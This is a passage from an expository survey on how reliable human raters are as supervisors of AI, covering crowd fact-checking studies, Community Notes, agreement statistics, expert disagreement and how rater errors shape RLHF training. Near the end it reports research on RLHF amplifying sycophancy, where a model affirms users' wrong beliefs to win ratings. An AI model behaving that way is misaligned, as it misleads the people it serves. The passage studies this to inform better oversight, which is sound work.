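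Godel's result is also less certain than it looks. Resnick and colleagues point out that with 135 articles, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Chance could explain much of the gap between the crowd and the professionals. The two studies' results may differ mainly in how far a crowd falls short of one professional.

The amount of text raters saw probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Godel's crowd saw more text, which should have helped them. In *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people judged stories more accurately when they could read the full article than when they saw only the headline and lede.

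#### A test with both sets of articles

Resnick and colleagues collected 374 articles from the two earlier projects, but six had gone offline by the time their journalists rated them. One group of lay raters read each article and judged how misleading it was. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed links from the second group. In each group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article.

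Four journalists also rated the articles. To judge laypeople and journalists by the same standard, the researchers scored every panel by how well its average rating predicted the rating of one journalist outside the panel. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at .65, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at .73. The table shows how many laypeople it took to do equally well.

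| Lay raters | To equal one journalist | To equal three journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Read the article only | About 8 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence | About 4 | About 15 |
| Reviewed links that others had found | About 4 | More than 54 |

The average rating of 18 laypeople who searched for evidence had a correlation of .74 with a single journalist's rating. That is close to the maximum, because one journalist's rating is noisy. If each journalist's rating is the journalists' shared view plus random error, even a panel that knew the shared view exactly would have a correlation of only about .81 with one journalist, which is the square root of the .65 correlation between two journalists. By the same reasoning, the laypeople's average had a correlation of about .92 with the shared view. These correlations don't measure how often the shared view was correct.

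The raters who reviewed other people's links agreed with each other more than the searchers did, and the liberals and conservatives among them gave slightly closer ratings. But large panels of these raters predicted the journalists' ratings less well than large panels of searchers did. Resnick and colleagues suspect that looking at the same links led the raters to make the same mistakes. The correlated judges discussed earlier also agreed more without a matching gain in accuracy.

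This study also tested whether Godel's articles were simply harder. On 98 articles from fringe sites, the kind Godel and colleagues had used, panels of 19 or more laypeople still did better than three journalists. But the journalists found these articles hard too, and the correlation between their ratings fell to .47, which made them easier to beat.

The age of the articles could still explain Godel's result. Resnick's raters judged stories months after publication, when follow-up reports or fact-checks might already have been online. Godel's raters judged them within three days of publication. None of the three studies varied an article's age alone, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The possible effect of age matters for AI supervision because a model can produce a new false claim that nobody has checked yet.

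#### Does searching help or mislead?

Other experiments suggest that searching online to evaluate a false article can make people more likely to believe it. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this effect in five experiments. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that encouraging people to search increased belief in both true and false stories.

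These findings can be consistent with Resnick's. Searching could worsen calibration by making raters too trusting of every story, without making them worse at telling true stories from false ones. Resnick's measure is a correlation, so it wouldn't detect a rise in trust that was the same for every story. With such a rise, a platform that blocked stories below a fixed credibility score would let more false ones through.

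Resnick's searchers may also have been unusually careful. Their instructions were more complicated, and more people failed the qualification test for that group. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of selecting more diligent raters.

### When professionals disagree

All these studies use the judgment of professionals as the correct answer, so their ground truth also comes from pooling people's opinions. In Allen's study, the three fact-checkers rated each article as true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three agreed on 49.3% of articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%.

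The crowd did much better on articles where the fact-checkers agreed. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 for articles with a unanimous verdict, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the others. Where the fact-checkers disagreed, some of the crowd's apparent errors may be the fact-checkers' errors, or reasonable answers to a question with no clear answer. A developer who tests raters against one expert's labels would count all of these as the raters' mistakes.

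Political differences between raters make their agreement with experts harder to interpret. Liberal raters agreed with the journalists more than conservative raters did in Resnick's study, and Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did in Allen's. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether liberals were better informed or shared a bias with the journalists.

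Ordinary raters disagree even more. For *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), American crowd workers used a search engine to check statements by US and Australian politicians. They agreed little on any of the three rating scales, but their judgments separated true from false statements once the researchers merged neighboring categories. Many of the disagreements were probably about degrees of truth, which matter less when the only decision is whether to flag a claim.

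### Community Notes

In these experiments, researchers assigned articles to paid raters, but Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social media site X, relies on volunteers who choose what to check. A contributor writes a note on a post, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. The public sees the note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X uses this "bridging" rule to keep one political side from outvoting the other. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking program in the United States with a similar system.

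The rule can stop a bad note. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it.

Accurate notes also often fail to appear. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate analyzed 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that contributors had written accurate notes on 209 of them, but the system did not show those notes to the public (Fortune, 2024).

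#### How many false posts get a note?

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, about because they questioned the posts' accuracy. Only 3.3% of the posts had a visible note when the researchers checked, and 84.4% had no note, visible or hidden. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true and the rest false.

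A note was visible on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. By these figures, about four in five visible notes were on false posts, so a note is fairly good evidence against a particular post. Some of the visible notes on "true" posts may also have been justified, since 37.4% of them added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. But 93% of the false posts had no visible note, so the absence of a note is only weak evidence that a post is true.

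Visible notes would also give a very poor estimate of the overall rate of false posts. They appeared on about 4% of the posts with a clear verdict, while Grok judged 49% of those posts false. The strict threshold for showing notes distorts the estimated rate much as the majority vote did in the earlier example.

Grok is an imperfect standard. When Wack and Warren had another AI system, Perplexity, check a sample, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. In a study of 188 posts that they cite, an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are too small to explain why so few posts had notes.

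X publicly shows only notes that call a post misleading, so it showed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote defending the accuracy of posts in this sample. Someone who doubts a true post therefore can't learn from Community Notes that the crowd found it accurate.

#### Raters skip the hard cases

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed at least one note calling the post misleading. They asked 382 other people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Of the posts, 6.9% received a visible note. The rate was 10.5% for claims that seemed easy to check, but 4.6% for those that seemed believable and hard to check.

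Contributors wrote about as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but the notes on hard claims received fewer ratings. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings, and the number of "not helpful" ratings barely changed. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters were avoiding effort rather than expressing disagreement. The notes on hard claims also contained fewer links to sources, so some may have been less convincing. An automated check found no clear sign that the hard claims were more likely to be true.

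The people who judged difficulty agreed very little, and only two rated each post. This noise probably makes the measured effect of difficulty too small. The findings suggest that a volunteer crowd gives the least attention to plausible falsehoods, which are also the most likely to mislead. A company that pays people to rate AI answers can at least assign the difficult ones, although this doesn't ensure careful checking.

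#### How independent is the crowd?

Community Notes also depends on the professional fact-checkers it might replace. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes cite fact-checking organizations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes on posts linked to broader misinformation narratives were twice as likely as other notes to cite them.

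Contributors who cite the same fact-check share any mistakes in it, and the crowd may become less accurate if professional fact-checking shrinks. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta's independent Oversight Board raised a similar concern about the program's dependence on reliable outside information. The Board also warned that consensus may stop being a good guide to accuracy where organized groups can coordinate many accounts.

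## How much do raters agree about a single model output, and does agreement mean they are right?

The news studies could compare crowds with professional fact-checkers, but nobody has prepared correct verdicts for most of an AI model's answers. Developers therefore often have several people judge the same output, then report how much the raters agree. High agreement is evidence that the raters applied a similar standard, but they may all have made the same mistake.

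### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers and each flags 10 as wrong. They both flag 3 and both pass 83, so they agree on 86%. But two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree on about 82%, because they would both pass about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both flag about 1 (0.1 × 0.1).

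Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The table compares these raters with another pair, who also agree on 86% of answers but each flag half of them.

| Each rater flags | Both flag | Both pass | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
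|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 3 | 83 | 86% | 82% | 0.22 |
| 50 of 100 | 43 | 43 | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Its value for the first pair of raters is 0.23, almost the same as kappa.

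A low kappa is a warning for anyone who wants to find the wrong answers, since the first pair flagged 17 answers between them and agreed on only 3. But if a sample contains hardly any wrong answers, raters have little chance to show they can recognize one, and kappa may be low even for good raters, so it is best to look at both figures.

### How reliable is an average of several raters?

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters when the ratings of any two have a correlation of *r*:

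reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

We can think of *r* as the share of the variation in one person's ratings that all raters have in common. Averaging *k* raters' ratings leaves this common part unchanged and divides the rest, 1 − *r*, by *k*.

| Correlation between two raters | Average of 3 | Average of 9 | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
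| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As with the ratings of spoken language, reliability here means consistency, so raters can agree because they share errors as well as because they recognize true quality. Suppose true quality accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings, a shared fondness for confident prose for another 30%, and individual differences for 40%. The correlation between two raters is then 0.6, and the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of 0.93. But even the average of an unlimited panel would correlate only 0.71 with true quality (the square root of 30/60), because half of the variation that raters share is error.

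*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found almost perfect agreement among nine people who scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the reported reliability of the nine raters' average was 0.996, which is the value expected from that correlation. But the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. Many of them were probably so plainly bad that anyone could sort them, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would agree on a current model's answers.

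Tiwari also had two small LLM judges score every answer three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340, and the more consistent judge scored answers an average of 23 points higher than the human raters did.

### How much do professionals agree?

Several recent benchmarks can be used to check whether experts agree more than ordinary raters. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without being told whether a person or an AI model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

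In HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for testing AI models, physicians judged whether a model's answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In *MKA*, a benchmark of professional tasks that involve blueprints, scans and other visual material, three experts checked each piece of AI work against a detailed list of criteria (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026).

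In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students rate GPT-5.4's assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The students noted whether each assessment included the four steps of the court's legal test, and rated how thoroughly it dealt with each step.

| What people judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
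|---|---|---|
| MKA: does the work meet a criterion that states the expected result? | 99.8% | about 0.99 |
| HealthBench: does the answer meet a criterion? | 77.5% | about 0.4 |
| GDPval: which piece of work is better? | 70.8% | about 0.4 |
| Legal assessments: is the step present? | 97% | 0.14 |
| Legal assessments: how thorough is the step? | 87% within one point | 0.09 |

The corrected figures for the first three rows are rough calculations from published results. For HealthBench, 77% of verdicts were "met", so two physicians who voted at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. GDPval counts a tie from one expert and a win from another as half an agreement, and chance agreement is about 50% when neither side usually wins. The HealthBench physicians agreed more often than the GDPval experts, but correcting for chance removes most of the difference.

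The legal ratings show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. Raina and colleagues describe the low alpha as an artifact of almost every rating being near the top of the scale. They have a point, because the students disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step was present. But when most scores are 4 or 5, people who chose between those two scores by tossing a coin would always agree "within one point". The ratings therefore help little in deciding which of two assessments is more thorough.

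The students' ratings were more useful in aggregate. GPT-5.4 had worked from three different sets of instructions, and all three students' average ratings ranked those sets in the same order. If each student had ranked them at random, all three would have agreed one time in 36.

#### What the legal study can say about LLM judges

Raina and colleagues also had three LLM judges rate the assessments. The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 for thoroughness, compared with 0.09), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges consistently follow a pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

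Much of the apparent gap between the judges and the students could come from noise in the students' scores. If we treat the students' alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three. Even a judge whose scores matched the students' shared view exactly would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). The best judge's correlation of 0.33 is about two-thirds of that.

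### Why agreement is high on some tasks and low on others

The MKA experts agreed almost perfectly because each criterion specified what to look for, such as a particular value and the allowed deviation from it. Singh and colleagues also removed many criteria that the work easily passed, so the agreement doesn't come from passing nearly everything. But someone still had to decide the right values. An expert spent three to eight hours preparing each task, including its criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. If both overlooked an error in the expected value, the raters would all agree that correct work was wrong.

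Graders can disagree widely when each one decides what to look for. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders worked from the same business case and reference solution but wrote their own criteria. On one case, their scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on each one. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) describes human raters who agreed fairly consistently on total scores for students' written answers but very little on some criteria. In one task, the near-total disagreement over whether an answer had a proper conclusion came mainly from one rater. A total score can hide this kind of problem, as can an average over many answers.

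Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. In GDPval, experts agreed most about work from the weaker models, which was easier to distinguish from human work. Chance explains part of this, because when one side nearly always wins, two raters will often agree without looking closely. The models in that study are now old, and experts may well find it harder to agree about current ones.

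*ClinConsensus* (2026) found similarly uneven agreement between two groups of physicians who graded medical answers from 23 model runs. Agreement fell below a low threshold in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models on which the groups agreed most, but in more than 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A single agreement figure for a whole benchmark can therefore overstate how much raters agree about some of the models.

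In HealthBench, physicians likewise agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over those in between. But Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, and this measure itself produces part of the pattern. Their best attempt to predict which cases would split the physicians, using features such as length and wording, had an AUC of 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. So a developer can't easily identify the contested answers in advance and send only those to more raters.

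### Do people agree with themselves?

If a person's verdict changes from one day to the next, we can't expect other people to match it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people's verdicts stay the same, using pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on the person's saved memories and the other did not. Ten participants compared the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

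| First judgment | Same reply preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Suppose each person has a settled preference in every pair, and each judgment matches it with probability *a*. Ignoring ties, two independent judgments agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For this to equal 68%, *a* must be 80%, so a single judgment would differ from the person's preference one time in five. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones.

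The study is small, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Still, people are plausibly less consistent when they see little difference. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which makes the data cleaner but leaves out close comparisons, where a developer may most need help.

Experts can be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a category between benign and cancerous, they repeated their first diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

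### Four causes of disagreement

Low agreement doesn't show why raters disagree, and a remedy for careless raters won't help if the instructions are unclear.

| Cause | Typical sign | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters contradict themselves on easy items or fail attention checks | More careful raters, or more of them |
| Unclear instructions | Raters are consistent with themselves but interpret the question differently | A clearer question |
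| Preferences that differ or are not settled | Stable disagreement despite a clear question, or answers that change with the wording | Reporting the range of views, or not relying on the answers |
| A hard question with a true answer | Raters disagree less when they have better evidence | More evidence, time or expertise |

Carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation was specific to individual cases. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of that variation could still come from momentary inattention.

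The instructions can be unclear even when every principle in them is reasonable. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One reply lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumor, another sends the person to a doctor, and another tells them to relax and sleep. The instructions don't rank accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety, so a rater's choice depends on which they put first. Buyl and colleagues found that raters in two public datasets on AI safety had a great deal of freedom to decide how to apply the principles, and often used it arbitrarily.

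Words such as "helpful" cause similar trouble. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Asking the same people again wouldn't reveal this, because each would give the same answer. Researchers would have to ask the raters how they understood the word, or check whether different groups use it differently.

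Other raters have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random over time. They distinguish people with no opinion from those who form one on the spot, based on whatever considerations come to mind. If someone chooses answer A in 75% of contexts, that may be a real but weak preference, and a developer could reasonably train a model on it. But if the choice depends on which answer appears first, the developer learns nothing from it about either answer.

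#### Missing information and medical uncertainty

HealthBench provides some of the best evidence that graders disagree more over vague questions than over hard ones. A separate group of physicians had labeled many of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out important information, compared with 13.4% of cases in which medicine has no clear answer and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

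Real medical uncertainty made no difference to physicians' agreement, possibly because physicians can agree that a question is open, and so that a good answer should say so. By contrast, when the patient's age or symptoms are missing, each physician may assume something different.

Filling in the missing details would probably reduce disagreement, but perhaps not by much. These categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still split on about one case in eight when nothing was unclear.

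### Should developers keep the disagreement or settle on one label?

Many datasets record only the majority's verdict, which hides how contested it was. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every verdict, so that a developer can distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. Keeping every verdict matters especially in HealthBench, where 94% of cases had exactly two graders. When they split, there is no majority, and any single label would be arbitrary.

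Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that several answers can be acceptable at once. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can sensibly be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia took its wider form. They had 20 Malaysians judge three replies to each of 107 prompts on local subjects, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one reply, so a system that kept only the most popular reply would have discarded other accepted replies.

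The 79% figure can't establish that the accepted replies reflect distinct cultural points of view. To support that claim, Chua and colleagues rely on the participants' written reasons. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted them at random at that rate, more than one reply would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that people often find several replies acceptable, which a forced choice would hide.

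The case for a single label is strongest when the question has a true answer. If three raters say a drug dose is safe and two say it isn't, the split is a useful warning, but it doesn't mean the dose is 60% safe. Someone also has to decide whether to release the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues add that disagreement shouldn't always be preserved as a diversity of values. A developer who models every rater's verdict may be modeling inattention or a misread question.

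It makes sense to store every rater's verdict, because a developer can't recover the separate verdicts from a single label. Storing them takes little effort once raters have given them, and the developer can always reduce them to one label later, chosen according to the question being asked.

#### How many raters is a classifier worth?

Disagreement among raters also makes automated classifiers harder to test. *Survey Equivalence* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that agrees with the majority as often as one typical person does, which is 95% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones. It would look excellent on a sample of mostly easy items and poor on a sample of mostly hard ones, even though it performs as well as one human rater on both.

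One proposal is to score a classifier by the number of raters it could replace, much as the earlier study compared lay panels with journalists. Researchers hold back one rater's label for each item and find the smallest number of other raters whose combined labels predict it as well as the classifier does. That number is the classifier's *survey equivalence*.

Suppose that on every item, 80% of people would choose one label and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen people would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the majority votes of larger groups would agree more often.

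| Raters whose majority makes the prediction | Match with one other person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 77% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

A classifier that matches one person's label 74% of the time does as well here as three raters combined, and nothing that gives one label per item could exceed 80%. Because the score measures how well a classifier predicts people's labels, a classifier that has learned their shared mistakes gets credit for repeating them.

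### Averaging bias: when one false sentence passes

People may share an error because they apply a more lenient rule than the one in their instructions. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied this in judgments of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. But most datasets contain just one human verdict per summary, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right.

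Zhang and colleagues took four datasets with human verdicts and split each summary into sentences. Five LLM judges then marked every sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0), and the researchers combined these marks in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, since one unsupported sentence makes it 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences out of three gets 0.67. If people follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, human verdicts should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean.

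The correlations below are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns cover summaries that people rated as faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence. An annotator checked a sample of those flagged sentences against the source.

| Dataset | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Share of passed summaries with such a flag | Flagged sentences found unsupported |
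|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | .39 | .41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | .19 | .24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | .40 | .41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | .39 | .47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, human verdicts agreed more closely with the average sentence score than with the lowest, whichever judge scored the sentences. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and the differences were mostly small.

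#### Could the judges' mistakes explain the result?

The minimum is very sensitive to errors by the LLM judges. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good sentences, it will fail 27% of faithful three-sentence summaries, because one false alarm is enough. The mean would change much less, so it could correlate better with human verdicts even if people had applied the strict rule perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors a judge could make before this became a problem. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. In the other two datasets, any judge better than chance would be accurate enough. They then had an annotator label 492 sentences without seeing the judges' marks. Every judge's estimated error rate was below the limit. The largest judge was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the highest error rate for any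 judge was 28.6%, on AggreFact-Other.

The check of flagged sentences supports the same conclusion more directly. Of the 78 sentences in the table's last column, 61 were unsupported, even though people had passed the summaries containing them. Some attributed a statement to the wrong person or source, and others overstated a claim or added details that the source didn't contain. In HaluEval, many were leftover website text, so some of the errors there may reflect how the dataset was assembled more than rater leniency. The check was also small and covered only errors that all five judges had caught.

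The mixed results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't rule out bias in those datasets. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues made a share of the verdicts lenient, passing any summary with at least half its sentences supported. The two correlations were equal on DiverSumm when 40% of verdicts were lenient, and differed by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% were. A large bias can therefore produce a small gap, but a small gap doesn't prove that there is bias, and the low share of suspicious summaries in AggreFact-CNN suggests that any bias there is minor.

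Human verdicts on single sentences also seem to follow the average claim more closely than the worst one. In two further datasets, people had judged each sentence separately, and LLM judges marked the claims inside it. The pattern held for every LLM judge in both datasets.

#### Why agreement can't reveal this bias

Suppose 1,000 summaries have five sentences each, and each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported. About 226 of the summaries will contain at least one unsupported sentence. If every rater passes a summary when most of its sentences are supported, they will all reject only about one summary and pass the other 225 or so that contain an error. The raters will agree on every summary, so if they reject at least one, any two of them will have a kappa of 1, and adding more raters will not change the verdicts.

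In this case the crowd would also get the overall error rate wrong, reporting about 0.1% instead of 23%, because all its mistakes are in the same direction. If a new model wrote half as many unsupported sentences, the true rate would fall to about 12%, but the raters would see almost no change. Real raters are less uniform, so they would probably notice some of the improvement.

The bias can also mislead developers choosing an automated checker. Developers often rank checkers by how well they match human verdicts on whole summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that a checker that overlooks isolated errors can then outrank one that catches them all.

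## What does a model learn from ratings that are right only on average?

When developers train a model on human verdicts, a rater's mistake can affect answers the rater never saw. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons. But if raters consistently overrate one kind of answer, the model can learn to give more answers of that kind.

### From comparisons to a training signal

The reward model in RLHF is usually a language model with an extra layer that produces a single number, the answer's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, which uses the same Bradley–Terry model as the leaderboards. But here every answer gets its own score *r*, and

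P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

This is the earlier formula with strength *s* = e^*r*. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%.

For each comparison, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the choice the rater made. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.31 if the probability is 73% and 1.31 if it is 27%. Developers adjust the reward model to minimize the average loss. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss on that pair is smallest when A's score is 1 point higher than B's.

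Only the difference between the scores matters, so a rater's general strictness has no effect. Most pairs get far fewer than 100 ratings. The reward model makes up for this by learning from many different pairs which features tend to make an answer win, so it averages over answers that share features.

When the developer then trains the language model to score highly, a penalty keeps it from changing too much. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the result of ideal training:

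new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. The smaller it is, the more the scores change the model's behavior. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to produce the same result without a separate reward model.

### When the mistakes are random

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability *p*, but a share *η* of all labels get reversed at random, perhaps because people press the wrong button. The data show a win for A if the rater prefers A and the label is intact, or if the rater prefers B and the label is reversed:

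P(A wins in the data) = (1 − *η*)*p* + *η*(1 − *p*) = *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*

*ROPO* (2024) derives the same relationship for DPO. It matches the earlier formula for win rates, with raters' accuracy equal to 1 − *η*. As long as *η* is below one half, the answer that raters prefer still wins more often. The table shows the effect on an answer with a true preference of 80%.

| Labels reversed | A's wins in the data | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
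|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | about 1.6 times |
| 25% | 65% | 4 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 44% | more data make the wrong order look certain |

The last column follows from a result by Chowdhury and colleagues. They prove an upper limit on the trained model's shortfall that is proportional to 1/((1 − 2*η*)√*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons. So *n* has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*η*)² to keep the limit the same.

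That guarantee applies to a corrected training loss, which requires an estimate of how many labels are reversed. Without the correction, the scores stay in the same order but the gaps between them shrink. With 25% of labels reversed, an 80% preference looks like a 65% one, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. In their experiments, ordinary DPO did significantly worse when many labels were reversed.

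Reward models seem to tolerate a moderate amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. A model trained on entirely random labels learned essentially nothing. Label noise hurt performance more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on others.

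Similar evidence comes from training with automatic checkers, which reward a model when its answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes a test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when these checkers make mistakes. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the errors. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

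Gupta and Joshi also describe a theory of how random errors affect learning. The speed of learning is proportional to

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

The raters in the opening example pass 70% of the wrong answers and flag 7.8% of the right ones, so their *J* is 0.22. If their mistakes were random, a model could still learn from their ratings, at about a fifth of the normal speed.

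### When the mistakes depend on the answer

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user's opinion. If raters make only random mistakes, each answer wins half the time, however many labels are reversed, so the reward model learns no difference between them. But if raters like agreement and the agreeable answer wins 73% of the time, the reward model scores it one point higher. For a language model that was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the formula for ideal training predicts the following.

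| Penalty *β* | Share of agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

Training can therefore turn a moderate preference in the ratings into behavior the model shows almost every time. It amplifies real differences in quality the same way, which is why RLHF works.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this mechanism for sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's belief even when that belief is wrong. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if answers that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than answers that don't. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behavior in every configuration they considered. They also derive a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

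Real raters do seem to lean this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing human preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

#### An experiment with planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how different errors affect training. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a checker that was always right and adding one kind of error at a time.

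| Error added to the checker | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
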